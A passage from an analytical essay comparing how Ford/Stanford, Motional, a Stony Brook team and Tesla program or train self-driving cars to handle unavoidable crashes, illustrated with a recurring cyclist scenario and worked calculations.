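3. Otherwise, the car follows the traffic code. It keeps to the speed limit even where human drivers habitually don't. Where the code calls for judgement, the car may help traffic along, for example by crossing the centre line to pass a double-parked vehicle when this is reasonably safe.

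The top rule is stricter than the law it comes from. Under Florida's last condition, a jury weighs one harm against another. D'Amato and colleagues instead test only whether there is a collision, regardless of its severity. This makes the rule much easier to program, but it is their own ethical choice, not settled law.

### Three margins around the car

To turn the rules into software, D'Amato and colleagues define three margins around the car. While other road users stay outside the widest one, the car can respond to them without an uncomfortable jolt. The next, the duty-of-care margin, is the smallest distance from another person or object that still counts as reasonable care. It depends on speed, the road surface and whether the other party is a vulnerable road user. The collision margin is close to zero, with a little added for sensor error. The car may break an explicit traffic rule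 only when a collision is imminent, which means the planner predicts that somebody will come within the collision margin.

The planner looks for a path in a fixed order and relaxes its requirements as it goes:

| What the path must do | The cyclist's case |
|---|---|
| Avoid the collision, keep the duty-of-care margin to everyone and obey the traffic code | No path does this |
| As above, but the cyclist may come inside the margin | The car can't stop in time or get past within its lane |
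| As above, but the car may break the traffic code if it can soon return to lawful driving or reach a safe state | Swerving brings the oncoming driver inside the margin |
| Soften the collision with all available braking and steering, and keep the margin to everyone but the cyclist | The car brakes fully in its lane |

The car hits the cyclist at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). This is a firmer commitment than Mobileye's formula for responsibility, which sets only a minimum for braking. The car could cross even a double yellow line if the oncoming lane were empty and there were room to pass. Gerdes describes the aim as resolving the conflict with the person who created it, "without bringing other people into it".

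The size of the margin still matters. Suppose both cars are 1.9 m wide and drive in the middle of lanes 3.5 m wide, so they would pass 1.6 m apart. By braking slightly less, the car could move 0.8 m left, to the centre line, but it would hit the cyclist at 24 km/h instead of 23. The move might turn a direct hit into a glancing one. It would also halve the gap to the oncoming car to 0.8 m, which is enough if the required margin is 0.5 m but not if it is 1 m. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overcautious margin can rule out evasive moves, but they give no figures, so the firm has to choose the margin itself.

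The rules work badly if there is a wall on the left instead of an oncoming car. They forbid the planner to bring any new person or object inside the margin, and they count every collision as harm, so the car would have to hit the cyclist even if hitting the wall would only bruise its passenger. Limiting the margin rule to people would fix this, but the firm would then have to decide how much harm its passenger should suffer to protect someone else. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) suggests one way to decide. Like the existing rules, it protects road users who had no part in creating the dilemma, but it aims to spread the expected harm equally among those involved, which could mean a bruise for the passenger.

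### The case against minimising harm

A car that minimises total harm has to predict the injuries a collision would cause, and D'Amato and colleagues think that no existing system can do this accurately. Their own planner also has to predict whether the oncoming driver will come inside the margin, but predicting a car's position is much easier than predicting injuries.

More accurate forecasts could even make matters worse. Patrick Lin pointed out that a cyclist with a helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimised harm might steer towards her rather than a cyclist without one. D'Amato and colleagues don't trust public opinion as a source of values either. In the Moral Machine results, American participants preferred to sacrifice elderly people, obese people and people with criminal records. That is a good reason not to take severity scores from a survey, but it isn't an objection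 to a planner like Munich's, which leaves out personal characteristics.

Gerdes also expects that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would "probably face significant liability", though he cites no court ruling. If the car instead stayed in its lane and the five died, their families could sue, but the manufacturer could at least argue that the car had done what the law requires of any driver.

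In their moral argument, D'Amato and colleagues follow the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that a person's rights take priority over a better total outcome. An oncoming driver who obeys the rules has a claim not to be hit to spare someone else. The argument doesn't depend on courts, and even a perfect forecast of injuries wouldn't remove the driver's claim.

### People who are not to blame

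The phrase "the person who created it" suggests that the cyclist bears the risk because the cyclist is at fault, which is hard to accept if the cyclist is six years old.

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen gives fault a central role. He imagines three students who race home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering into a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks the students should bear the risk, because they could have foreseen it and could easily have behaved differently. In a second case, misleading signs send three marathon runners onto an open road. They are no more responsible than the man on the footpath, so the driver should minimise harm by steering towards him. A small child is more like the runners than the students, so on this view the car should swerve at the oncoming driver if that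 would reduce the expected harm.

Under the Ford and Stanford rules, the car brakes in its lane whether the person at risk is a child or an adult. Lawlor defends this better than Gerdes does, because Lawlor relies on where people are instead of what they have done. Someone on the pavement, or in a lane where they are entitled to be, is in a safe space, and a car may not redirect danger there to save others. In Lawlor's example, a freak wind blows two pedestrians into the road. Neither is to blame, but the car should still brake and not swerve into a third who stayed on the pavement. If a motorcyclist jumps a red light with a passenger on the back, the passenger is also blameless, but the car still shouldn't swerve into the cyclist in the next lane.

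Engineers could build this, because sensors can find the edge of a lane. Sensors can't tell recklessness from bad luck, or reliably tell a child from a small adult. Kauppinen concedes that cars won't be able to judge responsibility in the near future, and treats this as a reason to restrict them where they mix with people. By contrast, the Munich planner gives less weight to people it classes as responsible, though it never ignores them entirely. Lawlor's approach seems better than either, but it does nothing extra for the child once the crash has begun, so the car has to protect the child earlier by driving at a safe speed. The model traffic code that American states adapt requires a speed that is reasonable given "actual and potential hazards", and a school at home time is such a hazard.

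Sometimes the car itself creates the danger. Kauppinen imagines a well-maintained car that goes out of control and heads for a woman sunbathing in a park. It can avoid her only by steering into a ravine, which would probably kill the car's user. He thinks the car should steer into the ravine, because the user chose to bring a fast, heavy machine near other people and the sunbather did nothing comparable. Lawlor also regards the inside of a lawfully driven car as a safe space, so his principle protects both the user and the sunbather and doesn't settle the case.

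The Ford and Stanford planner would apparently hit the sunbather, because it has to finish in a safe state, which rules out the ravine, and because it classes whoever it is about to hit as the "imminent hazard" even when its own failure caused the emergency. Kauppinen's answer is more convincing here, and it also fits Gerdes's aim of confining a conflict to whoever created it.

### Five people against one

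The rule is harder to accept when following it means hitting more people. Lawlor describes seven adults waiting to cross a road. One runs across and gets past the car's lane. Five follow too late and are still in its path, while the seventh stays on the pavement. The car can brake but still hit the five, swerve one way and hit the first runner, or swerve the other way and hit the person on the pavement.

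Lawlor says the car should brake. If cars swerved towards the smaller group, the five would in effect get the first runner killed, even though she had judged the gap correctly. Kauppinen would presumably agree, since the five were careless. But if the five had been as blameless as the marathon runners, he would decide by the number of people at risk, and D'Amato and colleagues would not.

In a case like this, refusing to compare the number of people at risk can lead to the loss of four lives. But it gives people some control over their own safety, because no car will deliberately turn towards them if they stay where they are allowed to be. That matters a lot to a cyclist in a city where most other road users are in cars. It would matter less if a policy of swerving lowered everybody's risk in advance, which is the condition the German Ethics Commission set for programming a car to reduce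 the number of injuries. Nobody has shown that a real swerving policy would meet that condition.

Protecting outsiders doesn't help the car choose between several people already in its path. Kauppinen thinks a driver should hit one innocent person instead of three, but the Ford and Stanford rules only require the planner to make the collision less severe.

### A small harm against a death

In another of Lawlor's cases, a truck appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays on course, it has a 90% chance of crashing, and each passenger would then have a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, it has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10% chance of dying.

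Stay: 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.8 expected deaths

Swerve: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 expected deaths

Lawlor still says the car should not swerve. He compares swerving to a surgeon performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent, at a 1% risk of killing him, to save five patients. Lawlor would allow a negligible risk to the pedestrian, but he thinks negligible means far below 1% and doesn't say how far below.

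The comparison isn't decisive, because people who go for a check-up haven't agreed to any risk for the sake of other patients, whereas everyone who uses a road imposes small risks on others and accepts them in return. Those everyday risks are far below 1%, which supports Lawlor's position. But staying on course leads to 180 times as many expected deaths as swerving, and at some ratio an absolute ban becomes very hard to defend to the people in the car.

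A slight injury raises the same problem. Suppose a swerve would save the cyclist's life but sprain the wrist of a driver waiting in the next lane. The Ford and Stanford rules forbid the swerve, although a Florida jury might well excuse a human driver for it, because a death is worse than a sprain. D'Amato and colleagues could reply that software can't be sure the injury will be slight, and that any exception brings severity scores back into the planner. That reply is convincing when two cars are approaching each other at 26 m/s, but not at walking pace, because so little energy is involved. An exception for very slow contact would keep most of the rule's simplicity.

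### Breaking rules for safety

Researchers in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia reached a similar view about traffic rules but proposed a different remedy. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Paula Palade of Jaguar Land Rover, examines answers to a consultation in which the Law Commission of England and Wales asked whether self-driving cars should ever speed or mount the kerb. The consultation drew responses from 178 organisations and individuals. Some wanted a complete ban on speeding. Others would allow it for five or ten seconds, for instance to let a car finish overtaking before it met oncoming traffic. Most would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, and about a third would also let it do so to keep traffic moving.

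Reed and colleagues concluded that neither existing rules nor new ones could cover every case. They want governments to consult the public and then write an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores outcomes and that every manufacturer's cars would have to use. They doubt that a network could learn such values from driving data. Crashes are too rare in the data, and recordings show what drivers did but not why. The manufacturer would also struggle to explain the car's decision in court.

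Their evidence that experts disagree about speeding and kerbs weakens D'Amato and colleagues' view that current law is complete enough to program from. But a goal function could make the car swerve into the oncoming driver whenever that gave a better total, which the duty of care rules out. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet supplied such a function. Its numbers would be as hard to agree on as engineers' severity scores.

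Both teams want elected lawmakers to control how cars behave. D'Amato and colleagues would have cars obey traffic law strictly, so that a new speed limit changes every car's speed at once. They accept that this may slow traffic, and want firms to ask regulators to change a bad rule rather than quietly ignore it. Strict obedience may also make cars less safe if it makes them hard to predict. Reed and colleagues cite Goodall's finding that automated cars were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, perhaps because of where and when they stopped at junctions.

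### After Argo AI

Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, the year the paper came out. But in January 2023 Gerdes said that Ford was using the principles to write requirements for automated vehicles, and he hoped other firms would adopt them as best practice. That July, in *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes (2023) argued that the duty of care already determines how safe is safe enough. He had some standing with regulators because he had helped develop the US government's policy on automated vehicles while at the Department of Transportation in 2016.

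No firm is publicly known to have adopted the principles, and Ford has not said that any car it sells follows them. Ford hired staff from Argo for a new subsidiary, Latitude AI, to develop hands-free, eyes-off driving for privately owned cars, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Ford creates Latitude AI subsidiary to develop future automated driving technologies*. Latitude's new system will arrive in 2027 on the Fathom, an electric pickup with a starting price of $28,350. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘The price is really the point’*, describes the system as a bet on cheap, supervised driving after years of robotaxi promises. It will drive from on-ramp to off-ramp on qualified highways, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for avoiding a crash.

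Ford plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road on certain highways from 2028, according to Claims Journal's *Ford Will Offer Its First Eyes-Off Driver-Assistance System in 2028* (2026). The software will then need its own response to an unavoidable crash. Latitude is already training its system with a "large driving model" that learns from real-world driving data, Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*. Such a model won't necessarily keep a duty-of-care margin just because careful drivers usually do. Engineers would have to train it to keep that margin or check its chosen path against it, and Ford does not appear to have said whether they will.

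## Motional: ranked rules and people's judgements of driving

The Ford and Stanford planner ranks three rules. Three years earlier, engineers at nuTonomy, a Boston company that later became Motional, published a general method for ranking as many rules as a car needs. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) reports that nuTonomy's own cars used the method with about 15 rules. Motional, now owned by Hyundai, later tested a ranking against people's judgements of simulated driving. It has since moved to a planner that learns from data.

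### How a rulebook ranks paths

A pass-or-fail rule can't help a car choose between paths that all break it. Censi and colleagues therefore define a rule as a score for how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above 45 km/h. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible.

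A rulebook is a set of these rules with priorities between some of them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if x does better on a higher-ranked rule. If the rules form a single list, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves down the list only if they tie.

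Engineers can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other. For example, when a stopped vehicle blocks part of the lane, the car can wait behind it, pass closely within the lane, or cross the lane line to leave more room. If the rule for getting past ranks above the rules for staying in the lane and leaving room, and those two are unranked, both ways of passing rank above waiting, but neither ranks above the other.

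Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a government could fix the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers. They prove that a manufacturer can add priorities, merge rules of equal rank, or put new rules at the bottom without reversing any preference in the original rulebook. Many countries could share one basic rulebook and add their own local rules.

### One change in the order

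nuTonomy tried the method on an unavoidable crash, using a Renault Zoe research car set up to drive on the left. The engineers made the planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and were creeping towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², which was too little to avoid a crash.

The planner first had a single collision rule, which scored the car's speed at impact. The car swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The engineers then split the rule and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that somebody else caused. With this change, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way. Censi and colleagues write that this kind of ranking "fully captures" Mobileye's model of responsibility.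 That is too strong, because Mobileye's formulas also determine how much room a car must leave before anything goes wrong.

The same change determines the outcome in the cyclist's case. The table reuses the invented risks of serious injury from the Munich planner's example. The cyclist is assumed to have ridden out without priority, so only a crash with the oncoming car would be the self-driving car's fault.

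| Rule, highest first | Brake in lane | Swerve left |
|---|---|---|
| Don't injure vulnerable road users | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Don't injure other people in a crash that is the car's fault | 0 | 0.12 |
| Don't injure the passenger | 0 | 0.12 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 1 |
| Drive smoothly | 1 | 1 |

The car swerves under this order because the top rule favours swerving and the lower rules don't count. If an engineer moves the fault rule to the top, the car brakes, although the scores haven't changed.

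If there were a wall on the left instead of an oncoming car, swerving might score 0 on the top two rules and 0.01 on the passenger's safety. The car would then hit the wall under either ordering of the rules, whereas the Ford and Stanford rules would have it hit the cyclist.

Anyone who has the list and the scores can work this out by hand. A regulator could require the fault rule to come first and check that it does. The Munich planner is harder to inspect this way. Raising one exponent from 1 to 4 reversed its decision, which few people would have guessed from the formula. But the order of the rules isn't enough to predict what a car will do. If the software had estimated the cyclist's risk from swerving at 0.28 instead of 0.12, the car would have braked under either order.

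### Rules that never trade off

A strict ranking ignores how much is at stake under the lower-ranked rules. As with the ranking credited to Google's early cars, putting vulnerable road users first would make the car swerve into oncoming traffic for the slightest reduction in the cyclist's risk. If fault came first, the car would hit the cyclist to spare the oncoming driver a one-in-a-thousand risk. A firm could have each rule ignore very small risks, but someone would have to decide what counts as very small. Censi and colleagues also let engineers combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which brings back the common scale that ranking was supposed to avoid.

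Leaving the top two rules unranked doesn't help either. Braking is worse for the cyclist, swerving is worse on fault, and there is no higher rule to decide between them. The car still has to do something, so in nuTonomy's method the developers add priorities until the order is complete. This means the firm decides how much room to give a parked van when the unranked rules are near the bottom of the list, and who gets hurt when they are at the top. Censi and colleagues recognise this danger, and say that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate.

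### The Reasonable Crowd

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, compared a Motional rulebook with the judgements of 65 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test of easy comparisons. For each choice, they watched two simulated videos of a car handling the same situation differently and picked the more reasonable driving. The researchers built 92 situations and 1,682 pairs of videos, and collected 40,560 choices, about 24 for each pair.

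Motional's experts had ranked 14 rules without seeing these data. They put collisions with vulnerable road users at the top, and any collision above every other kind of violation. Helou and colleagues stress that they were not proposing this ranking as the correct one. The researchers combined the participants' choices into one verdict for each pair and measured how often each method agreed with it:

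| Method | Agreement with the crowd's verdict |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, on the pairs it could rank | 78.9% |
| Random forest, a model trained on the choices | 82.3% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |

The rulebook could not rank 118 pairs, mostly because the experts had set no priority between leaving room on the left and leaving room on the right. Otherwise it did nearly as well as a model trained on the crowd's judgements, and it is much easier to explain.

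One pair of videos resembles the cyclist's case. In one video the car hits a pedestrian, and in the other it hits a vehicle. Of 34 participants, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle, and the rulebook also ranked it as better. The random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, even though it was trained on the crowd's choices. It may have got one of the gravest cases wrong because only about 14% of the pairs involved a collision. This mistake barely lowers a model's average accuracy.

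Another pair shows a drawback of never trading one rule off against another. The car either passed much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 participants preferred that it stray slightly, but the close pass was better under the rulebook because driving on the correct side ranked higher. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small violations of a higher rule and learning from data what counts as small.

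The study is more informative about everyday driving than about crashes. It included no bicycles, traffic lights or bad weather, and the other road users followed fixed paths. It was sometimes unclear from the videos whether the car had hit anything.

### Judging driving and demonstrating it

Imitation learning bases a car's behaviour on what drivers do, while Motional's participants said what a driver should do. The two can differ a lot in an emergency. When a driver hits a cyclist at 43 km/h, the crash shows that the driver reacted slowly, not how much the driver thinks the cyclist matters. A recording also shows only one response to a situation, whereas researchers can simulate the same emergency with several endings and ask people to compare them.

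Judgements have weaknesses too. Helou and colleagues point out that people struggle to judge speed and comfort from a simulation. The viewers also have nothing to lose, and participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys approved of self-sacrificing cars that they didn't want to buy. Helou and colleagues think using both sources is desirable, which seems right for ordinary driving. For unavoidable crashes, judgements are more promising because there is little good driving to copy.

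### Training crash decisions on human feedback

In August 2026 a team at Stony Brook University used judgements to train a network for unavoidable crashes. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and makes the car keep course, swerve left or swerve right. The team wrote 200 crash scenarios and kept 40 of them for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each path.

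Two people with no training in ethics looked at pairs of responses and chose the more ethically appropriate one. A reward model learned from their choices to give each response a score R, using this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trained the network to choose actions with a high reward. That reward combined the learned score, weighted 0.7, with a set of fixed safety terms, weighted 0.3.

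Mbrice and colleagues checked the network against two ethical theories. Their utilitarian rule is to take the path with the fewest pedestrian casualties. Their Kantian rule is to always stay on course, on the grounds that a car must never use one person as a means of saving others. The network learned the Kantian answer reliably, but that answer never changes, so a program that ignored the scene would do just as well. The team therefore treats this result only as a check that the training worked.

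The utilitarian network gave the prescribed answer in 42.5% of test cases when it learned from human feedback, and in up to 90.3% without it. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the network learned ethics as people practise it.

The evidence for this is weak. After training on feedback, the network never swerved left, although that was the utilitarian answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't explain why a network would swerve right but never left. Mbrice and colleagues also found that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the raters' choices, and this overfitting is a simpler explanation. They acknowledge that two raters are too few to show what people generally prefer.

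They also measured success against a theory that nobody had asked the raters to follow. If the aim is to learn people's values, the test should be whether the network predicts the same raters' choices in new scenarios, which is roughly how Helou and colleagues tested their models.

The network's options are a bigger problem for the cyclist because they don't include braking. Full braking roughly halves the speed at which the car hits the cyclist, but "keep course", taken literally, means not braking.

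### Whose judgements count

More raters would make the results steadier but wouldn't settle whose judgements should count. Motional wanted experienced drivers as raters. That excludes children and many cyclists, who are among the people most at risk in a crash. More than two million people took part in the Moral Machine, but German law still forbids cars to act on their preference for sparing the young.

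People's judgements seem most useful for finding faults in particular rules. Motional's participants showed that its rulebook needed rules about yielding at crosswalks, and that the room a car leaves for pedestrians on the road should increase more with speed. But Censi and colleagues' preference for public regulation is more convincing for choosing which rule comes first, because a majority of drivers could vote for a ranking that protects drivers.

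Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals. Regulators would then have 19,900 pairs of rules to rank. Censi and colleagues propose sorting the rules into a dozen groups, which would leave 66 pairs of groups, a manageable number for a public debate.

### What Motional uses now

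Motional has been moving away from hand-written rules. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, explains that rule-based planners become brittle as they grow, because their rules conflict in ways nobody foresaw. In the new planner, a trained network and a conventional path generator propose paths, and a second trained model ranks them for safety, comfort and likeness to human driving. Reinforcement learning adds explicit rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules. The firm's priorities therefore depend on the relative sizes of these rewards, which it is not known to have published.

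Motional's chief executive, Laura Major (2025), wrote in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* that a purely end-to-end learned system might get 95% of the way, which isn't good enough to remove the driver. Motional therefore combines its trained models with "safety backstops". One of them is an emergency braking system that runs alongside the main software with its own sensing and control hardware, according to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026).

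*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes how engineers from Motional and MIT made an experimental planner base its decisions on concepts that people can read, such as "Close to Cyclist". In one test, the car detected a cyclist and stopped, but the display showed that the planner wasn't taking the cyclist into account. The safety driver became more cautious, and later analysis confirmed that a backup system had done the braking. The planner was an early version with known gaps. Using readable concepts made it less than 1% worse at driving, so firms have little excuse for not trying something similar. The concepts show what a planner is responding to, but not whom it would protect first.

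If emergency braking also takes over in the running example, the car will probably brake in its lane. That may well be the best outcome, but the car would brake because the system is built to brake for whatever is ahead, and nobody would have ranked the cyclist against the oncoming driver.

Motional began a fully driverless commercial service with Uber in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026, according to Nam (2026) in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*. Motional's *Safety Drives Us* outlines the service's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for this use. The firm bases its benchmarks on expert human drivers and crash statistics, and tracks collisions, near misses and compliance with traffic rules. The outline has no ranked list of rules, and Motional is not known to have said whether its cars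 would ever swerve towards one person to spare another.

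## Tesla: learning values from human driving

Tesla relies on one trained network to drive the car, while Motional adds separately engineered safeguards to its trained models. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, argues that a network like Tesla's also learns human values. In October 2025 he wrote on X that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" and that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value", according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

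Few carmakers have said anything like this. If Elluswamy is right, nobody at Tesla needs to assign a score to a head-on crash or decide which rule takes priority, because the network learns what matters to drivers from how millions of them drive. That is plausible for everyday driving, but much less so for the second before a crash.

Most Teslas that run this software still need a driver to supervise them. Tesla sold it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a European road-safety group. Even a driver who is watching the road has just a little over a second to react when a cyclist appears 12 m ahead, so the software's response often decides the outcome. Tesla also runs robotaxis in Texas, some with nobody supervising from inside the car.

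### A puddle beside an oncoming lane

Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, presented his favourite example, which involves no victim, at a computer-vision conference that October. A Tesla was on a two-way road with a large puddle in its lane. The oncoming lane was empty and the car had a clear view a long way ahead, so it drove round the puddle. Elluswamy said the right choice was obvious to anyone looking at the scene but very hard to write as a cost function.

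In February 2026, Elluswamy used the puddle example again in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. He explained that an engineer might write one rule against entering the oncoming lane and another against driving through puddles, but the two rules then conflict and someone has to solve a "tiny trolley problem" (Elluswamy, 2026). Checking for an oncoming car isn't enough, because the road may look empty only because something is blocking the view.

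The choice can be finely balanced, as an example with some invented numbers shows. Suppose an engineer scores driving through the puddle at 1 and a collision with an oncoming vehicle at 20,000, the figure in Google's patent. If the chance of that collision is 1 in 100,000, going round scores 0.2, so the car should go round. If a bend hides part of the road and raises the chance to 1 in 10,000, going round scores 2, so the car should drive through the puddle.

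The formula gets both cases right, so cost functions can handle the puddle in principle, but the numbers are hard to supply. The chance of a collision depends on the bend, the rain and how fast people drive on that road. The puddle's score depends on its depth and on whether the car would soak someone on the pavement. An engineer would need to anticipate all this for puddles, then do the same for potholes and fallen branches.

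Comfort is just as hard to put into rules. A car can approach an obstacle quickly and brake late, or brake early and arrive smoothly. Elluswamy pointed out that people dislike both extremes and that the best moment to brake depends on speed and situation. In another of his clips, a car waits for chickens to cross the road, including a straggler. In a third, a car backs up and drives round geese that are standing still. He joked that the alternative would be to build a chicken-leg detector.

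Motional's experience supports him, since its ranked rules favoured a close pass that every viewer rejected. A person can recognise reasonable driving without being able to state the rule behind it, and recordings of reasonable driving are easy to collect. Over a year, the way a fleet drives around puddles, parked cars and slow cyclists probably affects more people than its response to unavoidable crashes. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) argued that mundane situations pose new ethical problems, such as how to balance efficient travel against its effect on the environment.

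In another talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (June 2026), Elluswamy disagreed with people who dismiss the trolley problem as something professors made up. "Actually the opposite is true," he said, because driving is full of small value judgements. He is right about that. But the driver who meets the cyclist doesn't have the several seconds to think or the harmless option that a driver approaching a puddle has, and the fleet doesn't have thousands of such encounters a day, as it does with puddles.

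Copying human drivers also preserves their conventions. The World Economic Forum article raised the question of whether streets would still need crosswalks if self-driving cars made it safe to cross anywhere. Training a network to match today's drivers can't address that question, because the recordings come from streets where people cross at crosswalks.

### How a network copies a driver

Tesla's network takes in video from eight cameras, along with the car's speed, the navigation route and sound. Thirty seconds of this input comes to roughly two billion tokens, the small units the software divides its input into. The network turns them into two numbers 36 times a second, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking.

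Engineers who want a network to imitate drivers start with recordings of what the sensors registered and what the driver did. They then adjust the network to make a measure of its mistakes, called the loss, as small as possible. A simple version is:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ (π(sᵢ; θ) − aᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the scene at recorded moment i, aᵢ is what the driver did, and π(sᵢ; θ) is what the network would have done. θ is all the adjustable numbers inside the network, and N is the number of recorded moments. The loss is the average squared difference between what the driver did and what the network would have done. Training changes θ in small steps that each lower the loss a little, until further changes stop helping.

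The formula contains no term for injuries, traffic law or fault. A steering error on an empty motorway adds as much to the loss as an equally large error beside a cyclist. Anything the network learns about the value of a cyclist's safety comes from drivers who steered and braked as if that safety mattered.

Imitation is only part of Tesla's method. In February Elluswamy described the correct output as the action the human took "or whatever optimized the reward", and he confirmed that Tesla's simulator penalises collisions. But his claim about values is based on the data from human drivers.

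### Eight hundred who brake and two hundred who swerve

Suppose Tesla has recordings of 1,000 emergencies that match the running example, with a cyclist 12 m ahead and a car coming the other way. In 800 of them, the driver brakes as hard as possible, at 8 m/s², and doesn't steer. In the other 200, the driver swerves left as hard as possible, accelerating sideways at 8 m/s², and doesn't brake. The split is invented, and nothing in the network's input distinguishes the two groups.

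A network that minimises the squared error learns the average of what the drivers did. It brakes at 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 m/s² and accelerates to the left at 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 m/s². If it reacts as quickly as the car in the running example, it has 8.1 m left:

v² = 13² − (2 × 6.4 × 8.1) = 65.3, and v ≈ 8.1 m/s

The car drifts about half a metre to the left and hits the cyclist at 29 km/h, whereas full braking would have cut the impact speed to 23 km/h. None of the thousand drivers did this or would defend it.

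The problem goes away if the loss uses the size of each error instead of its square, because the best answer is then the median, not the average. Most drivers braked fully and steered straight, so the network does too.

Engineers can also have the network give a probability for each action, using a different loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

The term p(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ) is the probability the network assigned to what the driver did. The logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low. In this case the loss is lowest when the network assigns 80% to braking and 20% to swerving. Someone still has to decide whether the car always takes the most likely action or picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities.

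| Training objective | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Smallest squared error | Brakes less than fully and drifts left |
| Smallest absolute error | Brakes fully in its lane |
| Probabilities, taking the likeliest action | Brakes fully in its lane |
| Probabilities, drawing at random | Brakes four times in five and swerves once |

The last two cars have the same network and data but endanger different people. With the invented risks from the Munich planner's example, always braking would cause 270 serious injuries in 1,000 emergencies, all to cyclists. Drawing at random would cause 288: 240 to cyclists, 24 to oncoming drivers and 24 to passengers. The random draw reproduces human behaviour more faithfully, but it would be very hard to justify to one of the 24 oncoming drivers it would injure.

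Engineers have long known about the averaging problem, so Tesla presumably avoids it, but the company is not known to have published its loss function. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that it would be absurd to hold a car to a moral obligation not to kill, but not absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives. All four options in this example could equally be called "learning from humans," but the choice of objective determines whether an oncoming driver is ever in danger.

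### What copying misses

Serious crashes are rare in the data. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet could produce 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours. At Mobileye's figure of one fatal accident per million hours, that would include about four fatal accidents a day, so Tesla has access to more crashes than almost anyone. But a million hours contain 3.6 billion seconds, and the second in which a driver responds to a cyclist has almost no effect on the network's average score. A network that doesn't respond to emergencies can therefore still score very well.

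Reed and colleagues raised the same objection. Elluswamy's answer is to search the fleet for rare events, which gives the network more examples but doesn't show why the drivers acted as they did.

A second weakness is that the network learns from scenes produced by human driving, but on the road its own actions affect what it encounters next. A small mistake can take the car into a position that careful drivers seldom get into, so few recordings show how to recover. Suppose one command in 10,000 does this. At 36 commands a second, the chance of it happening within a minute is 1 − 0.9999²¹⁶⁰, or about 19%. If the car approaches a cyclist faster and closer than people usually do, the network has the least guidance when a bad decision is most likely to hurt the cyclist.

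Elluswamy acknowledged in 2025 that a network trained on a large amount of driving may look excellent when engineers compare it with recordings and still drive badly. He called evaluation Tesla's hardest technical problem.

The network can also learn to take the right action for the wrong reason. Because it turns two billion input tokens into two output numbers, many accidental patterns will fit the recordings. Elluswamy gave the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are moving. A more ordinary shortcut is to repeat the previous command. If a driver changes pedals twice in a minute, this gives the right answer for 2,158 of 2,160 commands, but one of the two errors occurs when the driver starts to brake for the cyclist.

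The network should not learn every real pattern in human driving. A network that accurately copied the Portland drivers in Himmelreich's example would yield less often to black pedestrians, and its training loss would be lower as a result.

### Choosing which drivers to copy

Elluswamy doesn't think all human driving is good enough to copy. In June he said that some people "do horrible things for no good reason, maybe for fun". Tesla therefore has to choose whose driving the network should learn from, and that choice depends on the company's own values.

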